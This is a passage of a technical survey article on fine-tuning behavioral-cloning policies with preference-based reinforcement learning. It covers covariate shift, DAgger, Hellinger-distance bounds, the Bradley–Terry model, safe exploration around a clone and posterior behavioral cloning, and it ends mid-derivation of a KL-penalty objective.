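# Starting preference-based reinforcement learning from a policy cloned from expert demonstrations

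## Demonstrations, cloning and pairwise preferences

Preference-based fine-tuning of a cloned policy is a two-stage reinforcement learning method for training an agent on a task for which nobody has specified a numerical score. The agent first learns offline to imitate recordings of an expert. Then it acts for itself, and a person repeatedly picks the better of two attempts. Researchers have applied versions of the method to video games, robots and chat assistants.

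In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number called a reward after each action, and the agent learns by trial and error to increase the total. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why this is hard to do with physical robots or in health care. An untrained agent can damage hardware long before it learns anything useful, and even specialists struggle to express an informal goal as a correct reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behavior that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

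Cloning and preference learning were both in use before they were combined. ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's 1988 road-following system, learned to steer from expert data. According to *DART* (2017), a paper on robot imitation, Pomerleau noticed that a car trained this way would steer toward the edge of the road and fail to recover. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues extended learning from comparisons to large neural networks, training agents for Atari games and simulated robots on human choices between short clips. Ibarz and colleagues combined the two methods in 2018 by pre-training the agent on human demonstrations, according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). ChatGPT was also trained on demonstrations first and comparisons second.

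### The setting

A task has states (such as the positions of a robot's joints), actions, and dynamics, which are the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A run lasts $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, of each action under the policy, and of each next state under the dynamics.

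$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau) = d_0(s_1)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi_h(a_h \mid s_h)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)$$

The learner receives no reward. It has $n$ demonstrations, which are trajectories produced by an expert, and access to a person who can say which of two trajectories is better.

### Behavioral cloning

Behavioral cloning treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem: the input is a state, and the correct answer is the action that the expert took there. The standard version picks, from a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the one that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest total log-probability:

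$$\pi^{\text{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi_h(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)$$

The log loss is the negative of this sum. An expert action that the policy gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, one given 0.01 adds about 4.6, and one given zero makes the loss infinite. If the expert came to a junction four times and turned left three times, the policy that minimizes the loss turns left there with probability 0.75.

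Maximizing the log-probability of the individual actions also maximizes the probability of the complete demonstrations, because the logarithm turns the trajectory probability above into a sum in which only the action terms depend on the policy. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) builds its analysis on this fact. Like most theory of cloning, it also assumes realizability, meaning that the class $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy.

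### Covariate shift

A supervised learner normally meets the same kind of input in use as in training, but a cloned policy's own actions determine which states it meets next. A small error leads to a state that the expert seldom or never visited, where the policy has little or no data. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, and each new error moves it farther from the expert's states. Researchers call the mismatch between training states and encountered states covariate shift, and the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the phrase "compounding errors" for the result.

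Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the classic bound on how much worse a cloned policy can do than its expert in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then its expected loss over $H$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $H^2\epsilon$. This is because the chance of making an error during the run is at most $H\epsilon$, and one error can affect all $H$ steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the bound is 10, whereas it would be 0.1 if each error affected only its own step. The bound is tight because there are tasks where the excess loss grows with the square of the horizon.

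Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. The learner runs its current policy, the expert labels every state it reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. If the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, the performance gap between learner and expert grows only in proportion to $H$. However, the expert must be available throughout training. *DART* adds that human supervisors find this kind of correction difficult and that the robot has to enter dangerous states to receive it. Macuglia and colleagues replace this permanent expert with preference comparisons.

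### How far apart two policies are

Measuring how good a clone is, or how far later training has moved it, requires a distance between two policies. The usual approach compares the probability distributions over trajectories that the policies produce. Comparing their actions state by state is not enough, because a disagreement in a state that never occurs is harmless.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $Q$ to $P$ is the average, over samples from $P$, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

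$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal, and it depends on their order. If $P$ gives two actions 50% each and $Q$ gives them 90% and 10%, then $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is about 0.51 and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is about 0.37. If $P$ gives positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under $Q$, then $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite. When two policies act under the same dynamics, the dynamics cancel out of the ratio of their trajectory probabilities, so the divergence between their trajectory distributions is the sum over steps of the expected divergence between their action probabilities.

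The Hellinger distance stays finite. Its square is one minus the overlap of the two distributions:

$$H^2(P,Q)=1-\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}$$

Here $H$ with two arguments is the distance, while $H$ alone is still the horizon. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and swapping the two distributions doesn't change it. Foster and colleagues omit the normalization, so their squared values are twice as large.

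A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. For two such policies under the same dynamics, Macuglia and colleagues derive that the squared Hellinger distance is the probability that a run reaches a state where the policies choose different actions. If a trajectory contains such a state, at least one of the policies could not have produced it, so its term in the sum is zero. Both policies give every other trajectory the same probability, and the square root in its term equals that probability. The overlap is therefore the probability that the policies agree throughout a run, and the squared distance is one minus the overlap.

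Suppose that two policies have a 1% chance of diverging at each of 10 steps, given that they have agreed so far. They agree for the whole run with probability $0.99^{10}\approx 0.904$. Their squared Hellinger distance is about 0.096, and their Hellinger distance is about 0.31. A theorem's radius can therefore look large when it is stated in Hellinger distance rather than its square, even if the policies match on nine runs in ten.

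This meaning also gives a bound on how much value a clone can lose. The clone and the expert behave identically until they part, so if the total value of a run lies between 0 and $R$, the expected loss is at most $R$ times the chance that they part. In the example, that is under 10% of $R$. If the chance is as high as $H\epsilon$ and $R$ equals $H$, this gives the older quadratic bound, $H^2\epsilon$.

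Foster and colleagues improved on the quadratic bound by controlling the distance between whole runs directly. For a finite class of $|\Pi|$ policies that contains the expert, log-loss cloning satisfies, in the normalization used here,

$$H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi^{\text{BC}}},\mathbb{P}^{\text{expert}}\big)\;\le\;\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The horizon does not appear. A task with 5 states and 4 actions has $4^5 = 1024$ deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, and 100 demonstrations then suffice for a squared distance below 0.1 at 95% confidence, however long the runs. The horizon comes back if the policy has a separate rule for every step, because the number of candidates then grows with $H$. For an expert who acts partly at random, the guaranteed loss also shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. In tests on a simulated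 walker and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to be comparable across run lengths, the clones did no worse on long runs than on short ones.

The result is harder to apply to continuous actions, such as motor torques. Two deterministic controllers whose outputs differ only in the fifth decimal place count as disagreeing, so the Hellinger distance between them can be 1 even when they behave almost identically. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) raises this objection. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for a broad class of cloning algorithms the error can grow exponentially with the horizon, and that longer demonstrations do not help. These are worst-case results, and clones of the simulated walker, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth. Covariate shift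 in robotics therefore probably depends a good deal on how unstable the task is.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference comparison is a person's answer to which of two trajectories is better. To learn from such answers, one needs a model of how they relate to quality. Nearly all work in this area uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assigns each trajectory a utility $u(\tau)$ and makes the chance of preferring one trajectory a logistic function of the difference:

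$$\Pr(\tau^1\succ\tau^2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(\tau^1)-u(\tau^2))}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two options with equal utilities each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A utility difference of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance, since $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.731$, and differences of 2 and 3 give it 88% and 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats another. The probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change them.

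The theoretical work adds a feature map, a fixed function $\phi$ that turns a trajectory into a vector of $d$ numbers, and assumes that utility is a weighted sum of them, $u(\tau)=\langle\phi(\tau),w^*\rangle$. The learner knows $\phi$ and has to estimate the weights $w^*$. Suppose the features are whether the robot reached its target and how many jerky movements it made, with weights 2 and −0.5. A run that reaches the target with four jerks has utility 0. A run that misses it with two jerks has utility −1, and a person would prefer the first run 73% of the time. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) set up the problem this way in *Dueling RL*. Their features can describe the run as a whole and need not be sums over its steps. Macuglia and colleagues use simple features in their experiments, such as a count of visits to each state or the average of all states and actions. If people care about something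 that the features leave out, two policies may differ only in that respect, and the learner cannot tell which one people prefer, however many comparisons it collects.

Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks to predict a reward at each step, without hand-made features. They added up the predictions over each clip and used the totals in place of the utilities. They fitted the networks with the same log loss as in cloning, applied to the person's choice instead of the expert's action. While the agent kept training on the current reward estimate, its new behavior supplied clips for the next questions. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors needed three to five seconds per answer. Training for the simulated robots used 700 answers, or between 35 minutes and an hour of work at that pace. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

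The model only approximates human judgment. In its pure form, the error rate falls toward zero as the difference in quality grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even in easy cases. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random. Under that assumption, the probability of choosing the better option is 71% instead of 73% for a utility difference of 1, and it never exceeds 95%, however large the difference.

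### Regret with two policies per round

A comparison needs two trajectories, so in each round $t$ the learner runs two policies, $\pi_t^1$ and $\pi_t^2$, and receives one answer. Regret is the total utility lost along the way, compared with always using the best policy $\pi^*$. Pacchiano and colleagues charge each round with the average shortfall of the two:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u(\pi^*)-\frac{u(\pi_t^1)+u(\pi_t^2)}{2}\right]$$

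where $u(\pi)$ is the expected utility of a run of $\pi$. If the best policy is worth 10 and the learner tries policies worth 8 and 9, the round costs 1.5. A learner that never improved would pay 150 over 100 rounds. Theorists look for regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, typically as $\sqrt{T}$: four times as many rounds then cost only twice as much in total, and the average loss per round halves. Pacchiano and colleagues also define regret through win probabilities, as the margin by which the best policy would beat the two that ran. When features and weights are at most 1 in length, the two definitions agree up to constant factors.

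Regret is a suitable measure when every run has consequences, as with a robot working near people. In a simulator, the final policy may be all that matters. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) study this second case in *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback*, where the learner has to identify the best policy and is not penalized for bad trial runs.

Foster and colleagues let the expert be any policy and measure how much worse the clone is than the expert. Macuglia and colleagues use $\pi^*$ both for the expert who produced the demonstrations and for the policy with the highest utility, so their theory assumes the expert is optimal. However, one practical reason for asking people to compare runs is that the expert might not be optimal.

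### The two-stage recipe

In outline, the method has these steps:

1. Collect demonstrations and fit a policy to them by behavioral cloning.
2. Run two policies derived from the cloned one and show a person the two trajectories.
3. Update the estimate of utility from all the answers so far, and use it to choose better policies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the questions run out or the policy stops improving.

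A warm start means beginning online learning from a trained policy instead of a random one. Methods differ in how close later policies must stay to the cloned policy. BRIDGE, the algorithm of Macuglia and colleagues, searches only policies within a certain Hellinger distance of the cloned policy.

Comparisons help with two limits of cloning. First, the log loss treats an expert's good choices and mistakes alike, so if the expert overshoots a target in one run out of ten, a perfect clone does too. Second, the loss has no term for states the expert never visited, so the demonstrations give no reason to prefer one action over another there. A person comparing runs can prefer the one without the overshoot even if nobody demonstrated how to avoid it, and because the learner generates the runs, the comparisons cover states it actually reaches. Christiano and colleagues make a related point about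 tasks where people can recognize good behavior but cannot perform it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body.

A pairwise comparison yields at most one bit of information, and noise reduces that. If two runs are one unit of utility apart and either could be the better one, the person answers correctly 73% of the time, and the answer yields about 0.16 bits about which is better. A demonstration of ten steps with four possible actions per step can carry up to 20 bits about the expert's choices. Comparisons between poor runs yield much less. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the standard method as starting from a random policy, and two random runs of a difficult task usually fail in much the same way. With a utility gap of 0.1, the person's answer is nearly random and yields less than 0.002 bits, so it would take nearly ninety such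 questions to match one about runs a full unit apart. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2026) reports that existing preference-based methods explore poorly and often settle too early on suboptimal policies. A cloned policy already completes some of the task, so the person can compare its successes with its failures.

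## What a cloned policy offers as a starting point

Macuglia and colleagues describe the first stage of their method as learning a "safe initial policy" from demonstrations. The phrase can mean that the first runs resemble the expert's, that they violate no stated safety constraint, or that later exploration stays safe too, and one of these can be true when another is false.

Consider a two-legged robot that walks for 500 time steps per run and scores in proportion to the distance it covers. The expert scores 1 on average and never falls. In about one run in 50, the robot's foot slips. The expert recovers with a sidestep, but the clone continues its ordinary stride and falls, because its training data contain hardly any slips. These falls happen halfway through the run on average, so the clone's average score is 0.99.

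This clone behaves just like the expert in 98% of its runs and falls in the other 2%. If the owner tolerates one fall per 1,000 runs, that is 20 times the limit. Fine-tuning the clone with 300 comparisons takes 600 runs, so the robot would fall about 12 times even if its policy never changed, and exploration can add more falls.

Macuglia and colleagues formalize a problem with demonstrations, dynamics and preferences, but no safety constraint. Their main theorem bounds lost utility. Falls can lower utility, because people who dislike them will prefer runs without them, but a policy that walks faster and falls more often may still have higher utility.

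### From a safe expert to a safe learner

The argument that the whole procedure is safe rests on three premises:

1. The expert acts safely.
2. The clone matches the expert over whole runs.
3. Fine-tuning stays near the clone.

For deterministic policies, one can put a number on each premise and add them up:

$$f_{\text{tuned}}\;\le\; f_{\text{expert}}+p_{\text{clone}}+p_{\text{tuned}}$$

Here $f$ is the probability of a fall during a run, $p_{\text{clone}}$ is the probability that the clone departs from the expert's behavior during a run, and $p_{\text{tuned}}$ is the probability that the fine-tuned policy departs from the clone's. The inequality holds because a policy can add falls only in runs where it does something different. For policies that act partly at random, the same inequality holds if $p$ is replaced by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two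 policies' probabilities for any event. To meet a limit of one fall per 1,000 runs by this argument, the three terms must add up to less than 0.001.

The expert's own safety is hard to establish from demonstrations. An expert who falls in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of producing 100 demonstrations without a fall, so 100 clean runs are weak evidence against any rate below 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. If the operator deleted failed attempts before training, the record also understates how often the expert falls.

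### How closely the clone follows the expert

The bound that Foster and colleagues prove for log-loss cloning supports the second premise because it concerns whole runs. When the expert and the candidate policies are deterministic, a short calculation shows why the error shrinks as $1/n$. A candidate that departs from the expert in at least a fraction $p$ of runs agrees with all $n$ demonstrations with probability at most $(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$. With $|\Pi|$ candidates, the chance that any such candidate agrees with every demonstration is at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $p$ gives $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, the same expression as in the bound.

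A single contradicting action eliminates a candidate, so demonstrations rule out candidates quickly. A guarantee strict enough for safety still takes many demonstrations. With the 1,024 candidates of the earlier example, it takes about 1,000 to guarantee at 95% confidence that the clone departs from the expert in fewer than 1% of runs. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 10,000. Real clones may do much better than the guarantee.

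If the expert acts partly at random, a single action can't rule out a candidate policy, so the learner has to estimate how often the expert takes each action. Suppose the expert picks a long stride about half the time and a short one otherwise, and the long stride earns one more unit of reward. After $n$ demonstrations, the observed frequency typically differs from the true one by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.05 for 100 demonstrations and 0.025 for 400. The clone's expected reward differs from the expert's by the same amount. Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate in general, even if it can query the expert during training.

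Their upper bound shows what kind of randomness causes the slower rate. Up to constants, the loss in value is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+R\log n\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices matter: at each time step, it takes the squared difference between the value of the chosen action and the average value of the expert's choices in that state, and then adds up the expected results. An expert who only varies between equally good actions, such as different arm swings, has $\sigma^2=0$, which restores the $1/n$ rate up to a logarithm. Small tabular problems are a partial exception. There the clone copies observed frequencies, its over- and underestimates cancel, and the average loss can fall as $1/n$ even for a random expert, although an individual clone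 can still lose on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

If the expert never has a particular kind of accident, the bound on the clone's probability of having one shrinks at the faster rate, $1/n$, whether or not the expert is random. Suppose the expert never falls, and let $f$ be the clone's probability of falling. Runs with a fall add nothing to the overlap between the clone's distribution and the expert's, and the other runs add at most $\sqrt{1-f}$. The squared Hellinger distance is therefore at least $1-\sqrt{1-f} \ge f/2$. So $f$ is at most twice the squared distance, and the bound on the squared distance shrinks as $1/n$. If the expert sometimes falls, the clone's probability of falling is at most twice the expert's plus four times the squared distance.

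Average scores don't reveal such accidents. Foster and colleagues compared average rewards in their simulated-walker test, so a clone that always walks 1% too slowly would score about the same as one that falls halfway through every fiftieth run.

The guarantee also has conditions that may not hold for a walking robot. Longer runs are harmless only if they don't require a more complicated policy. When Foster and colleagues trained a small language model to close brackets in the right order, the clone lost more on longer sequences, and a measure of the expert network's complexity grew too. A robot can use the same rule to walk farther on the same floor, but it may need new rules for a longer obstacle course.

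Realizability can also fail. If a human operator sees ice that the robot's sensors miss, no candidate policy can reproduce the operator's behavior. Suppose the best candidate disagrees with the expert on one time step in 10,000. For cloning that minimizes the number of wrong actions, the bound contains a term of $500\times 0.0001$, or 5% of the maximum score, and more demonstrations don't remove it. Foster and colleagues avoid the factor of 500 for log-loss cloning, but only under a stricter condition on how well some candidate matches the expert's whole runs.

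One step in the proof shows that the probability that the clone and the expert choose differently at some point in a run is the same whichever of them controls the robot. An engineer can therefore estimate this probability from demonstrations kept out of training, before the clone ever moves the robot. This works when the robot chooses from a limited set of actions. With continuous motor torques, the engineer has to count nearly equal torques as the same choice, and the equality no longer holds.

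### Keeping the expert on call

DAgger, the algorithm of Ross and colleagues, addresses slips directly by having the expert label the states that the learner reaches. Its guarantee replaces one factor of $H$ in the quadratic bound with $u$, the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound on excess loss is then about $uH\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the learner's own states. If a stumble sets the expert back five time steps, the bound for a 500-step run with an error rate of one in 1,000 is 2.5, compared with 250 under the quadratic bound. If even the expert can't prevent the fall, $u$ can be as large as 500, which makes the bound no better than the quadratic one.

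With DAgger, however, the robot still falls. Ross and colleagues let the expert choose some actions in early rounds, when the learner makes many mistakes. In their tests, the version that gave the learner full control after the first round often worked best.

Foster and colleagues question how much the expert's presence adds. If the policy uses the same parameters at every time step and can represent the expert, no interactive method has a better worst-case guarantee than log-loss cloning. They also construct tasks on which DAgger needs far fewer runs than cloning. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but a mistake on it is easy to correct at the next step. They call this example somewhat contrived, but slips have a similar structure, because copying every detail of the expert's gait may be harder than learning the sidestep.

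### Staying near the clone

According to Macuglia and colleagues, restricting the search to a Hellinger ball around the clone keeps the learner out of unsafe regions. The restriction limits how many runs can change, but not what happens in them. A policy that copies the clone but adds a sidestep after each slip differs from it in 2% of runs, so its Hellinger distance from the clone is $\sqrt{0.02}\approx 0.14$. A policy that lacks the sidestep and makes the robot fall in another 2% of runs is just as far away. A ball with a radius of 0.3 includes policies that make the robot fall in another 9% of runs.

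The third premise therefore makes exploration safe only if the radius is tiny or the learner has information about which changes are dangerous. A tiny radius would exclude the sidestep along with the dangerous policies.

### Why a good clone can be hard to improve

A clone's score is also a poor guide to how easily fine-tuning can improve it. Most fine-tuning methods run the current policy and reinforce whatever worked, so the policy has to take a useful action before the learner can discover its value. Suppose the clone takes the sidestep after a slip with probability 0.001. Since the robot slips once in 50 runs, the learner would see a recovery about once in 50,000 runs. Until then, every slip ends in a fall, and the learner can't find out anything about sidestepping by comparing two such runs.

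Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, turn this into a definition. A policy $\pi$ covers the demonstrator's actions with parameter $\gamma$ if, for every state, time step and action,

$$\pi_h(a\mid s)\;\ge\;\gamma\,\pi^{\text{demo}}_h(a\mid s)$$

A learner that samples from $\pi$ may need $1/\gamma$ times as many tries as the demonstrator to produce a given action. In the example, $\gamma$ is at most 0.001.

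Standard cloning gives no useful lower bound on $\gamma$. In a small tabular problem, the clone takes each action in a visited state with the frequency seen in the data, so an action never recorded in that state gets probability zero. Suppose the demonstrator steps right one time in four in some unusual posture, and three demonstrations reach that posture. With probability $0.75^3\approx 0.42$, all three show a left step, and the clone will never step right there.

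Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that such gaps can make improvement impossible. For any $\epsilon$ up to 1/8, they construct a demonstrator and two environments. With fewer than $1/(20\epsilon)$ demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that every policy limited to the clone's actions scores more than $\epsilon$ below the demonstrator. For $\epsilon=0.001$, the result covers any dataset of fewer than 50 demonstrations. More runs of the clone don't help, because they never include the action that would show which environment it is in. The environments were built for the proof, but having too few examples of rare situations, which causes the problem, is common in robotics.

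### Adding variety where the data are thin

Random noise, the obvious remedy, does most of its harm in states where the clone already chose the right action. If the robot picks one of four actions at random on 1% of time steps, a 500-step run contains about five random actions. If each has a one-in-ten chance of toppling the robot, about 39% of runs end in a fall, yet the noise raises the chance of a sidestep after a slip by only 0.0025. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that uniform noise can't avoid this trade-off in some environments, where $\gamma$ can't exceed $64\epsilon/A$ if the policy has $A$ actions and may lose at most $\epsilon$ in value.

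Their method, posterior behavioral cloning, adds variety only where the demonstrations leave the expert's behavior uncertain. It starts from the assumption that all possible demonstrators are equally likely, updates on the data, and averages over the demonstrators according to how plausible they remain. In a tabular problem, an action that the demonstrator took $T(s,a)$ times in $T(s)$ visits to a state gets the probability

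$$\frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A}$$

In the posture where the expert stepped left all three times and four actions are possible, left has a probability of 4/7, or 57%, and each other action has 14%. In a state where the expert took the same action on all 1,000 visits, that action has a probability of 99.7%. The method mixes a small share of this policy into the ordinary clone.

The mixture keeps the clone's guarantee on expected reward, up to constants. Ignoring logarithms, it covers the demonstrator's rarer actions with $\gamma$ of about $1/(A+H)$, and the guarantee for common actions is weaker by up to another factor of $A$. No method that keeps the clone's reward guarantee can achieve a $\gamma$ better than about $1/A$ in general. These two values are close only if runs are short compared with the number of actions. For a robot with four actions and 500 time steps, the mixture's $\gamma$ is roughly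 1/500 and the limit is 1/4, so the guaranteed coverage is weak for long runs.

For continuous actions, Wagenmaker and colleagues train an ensemble of networks on resampled versions of the demonstrations and measure how much the networks' predictions differ in each state. They then add noise of that size to the recorded actions and train a single policy on the result. Training needs no rewards or extra runs.

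They tested the method on simulated and real robot arms. In the tests below, fine-tuning used 2,000 trial runs per task in simulation and 100 on the real arm. A network learned to estimate each action's value from whether these runs succeeded or failed. At each step, the robot sampled several actions from its original policy and took the one with the highest estimated value.

| Task | Standard clone, before → after | Posterior clone, before → after |
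|---|---|---|
| Lift (simulated) | 71.0% → 68.1% | 69.7% → 81.3% |
| Can (simulated) | 43.1% → 76.9% | 44.7% → 84.5% |
| Square (simulated) | 17.9% → 54.4% | 18.1% → 56.8% |
| 16 kitchen tasks (simulated) | 22.2% → 36.3% | 23.5% → 63.4% |
| Put corn in pot (real) | 3/20 → 5/20 | 7/20 → 13/20 |
| Pick up banana (real) | 2/20 → 10/20 | 4/20 → 16/20 |

The evidence is clearest on the kitchen tasks, where the two clones started almost level and the posterior clone was 27 percentage points ahead after the same fine-tuning. Uniform noise reached 47.6%, so much of the gain came from putting the noise in the right places. On Square, the difference was within the margin of error. The real-robot figures come from 20 trials each and ten demonstrations in total, and the posterior clone already had a higher success rate before fine-tuning. With two other fine-tuning algorithms, the posterior clone needed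 about half as many samples as the standard clone to reach 75% success on several simulated tasks.

A further test on Lift complicates the explanation. Wagenmaker and colleagues used one clone to collect the trial runs and another to supply the actions the robot chose from once it could estimate their value. Trial runs from the standard clone with actions from the posterior clone gave 82.7% success, while the reverse gave 29.4%. On Lift, the benefit came from having more actions to choose from at that later stage, and the posterior clone's more varied trial runs didn't help.

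All these experiments used success labels for fine-tuning, so preference comparisons could give a different gain. Failures also did little harm, because a robot arm that drops a banana can try again. The extra variety appears in unfamiliar states, and a walking robot in such a state is already off balance. If the clone falls after every slip, trying other movements can hardly increase the number of falls. Those movements might still damage a motor, even with a guarantee on expected reward.

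### Whether exploration needs coverage

The impossibility proof applies to learners that rely on running the clone. A learner could instead seek out behavior whose value it is unsure of. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study this option for language models, where the starting point is a pre-trained base model and a whole response counts as one action. Their target policy $\pi^*$ maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities:

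$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. This is roughly how many responses one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance. An action that the target always takes and the base model takes with probability 0.001 gives $C=1000$.

Passive learners need many judgments when coverage is poor. Online DPO, a common algorithm that samples responses from the current model and trains on the feedback, can need at least $C$ judgments, or $e^{R/\beta}$ if that is smaller, where $R$ is the maximum reward. XPO adds an exploration bonus and needs only about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ judgments to get within $\epsilon$ of the target, however poor the coverage. Here $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward.

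However, this reduction doesn't extend to computation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi prove that in the worst case, any algorithm that learns by sampling from such models must either collect feedback on a sizable share of all possible responses or draw about $C$ samples, up to the same kind of exponential cap. Their proof uses a case with one good response among many poor ones. The algorithm can find the good response by sampling from the base model until it appears, or by searching an exponentially large number of alternative models.

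The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, limits both computing time and human feedback when the base model's coverage is reasonable. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests feedback only on pairs whose features differ enough from those already judged. Poor coverage therefore increases computing time rather than the amount of feedback needed. The main results assume numerical rewards, but the algorithm works with pairs of responses and also applies to preferences.

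Long sequences make the problem worse. If a good response requires ten choices that each have a probability of 0.1 under the base model, $C$ is ten billion. Under additional assumptions about the optimal policy, an algorithm that can return to partly finished responses and explore from there replaces $C$ with a per-step value, which is 10 in this example.

These savings are harder to obtain on a physical robot. A language model can generate 1,000 responses and discard 999 before anyone reads them. A robot usually has to try a sidestep before anyone can tell whether it works, so 1,000 samples could mean 1,000 slips. A simulator or a learned model of the dynamics would avoid this if it predicted slips correctly. BRIDGE learns a dynamics model, but the first version is learned from the demonstrations, which contain hardly any slips in the walking example.

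## Ways to combine demonstrations with preferences

After cloning, a designer can discard the demonstrations or keep using them while people compare runs. Methods that keep them differ in whether they use them to train the policy, the reward model that estimates what people want, or both. These differences matter most when people prefer behavior that the expert rarely showed.

| Method | Where the demonstrations enter | What sets their weight | Their influence as comparisons accumulate |
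|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization only | The starting policy | How long training continues | Fades, on no set schedule |
| KL penalty | A cost for moving away from the clone | A coefficient $\beta$ | Stays unless $\beta$ falls |
| Added imitation loss | A second term in the policy's training loss | A coefficient $\lambda$ | Stays if $\lambda$ is fixed |
| Evidence about the reward | The initial belief about what people want | The expert's assumed reliability | Fades |
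| Joint training | The loss for the reward model and the policy together | The sizes of the data sets, or a coefficient | Fades only if the loss adds up single examples |

For example, a robot arm might be able to pick up a cup by the rim or by the handle. The expert used the rim in 90% of demonstrations and the handle in 10%, and the clone uses each grip at the same rate. To people, the handle is worth one more unit of reward than the rim, so under the Bradley–Terry model they choose it in 73% of comparisons.

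### Initialization only

The simplest method copies the clone's parameters $\theta^{\text{BC}}$ and then follows the gradient of the estimated reward $\hat r$, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_0=\theta^{\text{BC}},\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r(\tau)\big]$$

The demonstrations don't appear in the objective, so they affect which runs come first and how long learning takes. Suppose the arm's policy has one adjustable number, the log-odds of using the handle, and training follows the exact gradient in small steps. A clone that starts out using the handle 0.1% of the time needs about 76 times as many steps to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. Both eventually use the handle almost always. If the raters were mistaken about the handle, nothing in the objective would pull the policy back to the rim.

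Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, argue that this method wastes data. In one task, a simulated hand must pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The clone could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. The demonstrations show how to hit the nail, but the learner can use this only once it can hold the hammer reliably, and by then it no longer has the demonstrations. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a similar risk in earlier combined methods, in which the learner may forget information found only in the demonstrations, or never use it if it explores too little.

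### A penalty for leaving the clone

A KL penalty keeps the clone in the objective throughout training. For a single decision, the learner maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{BC}})$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^{*}(a)=\frac{\pi^{\text{BC}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a \pi^{\text{BC}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

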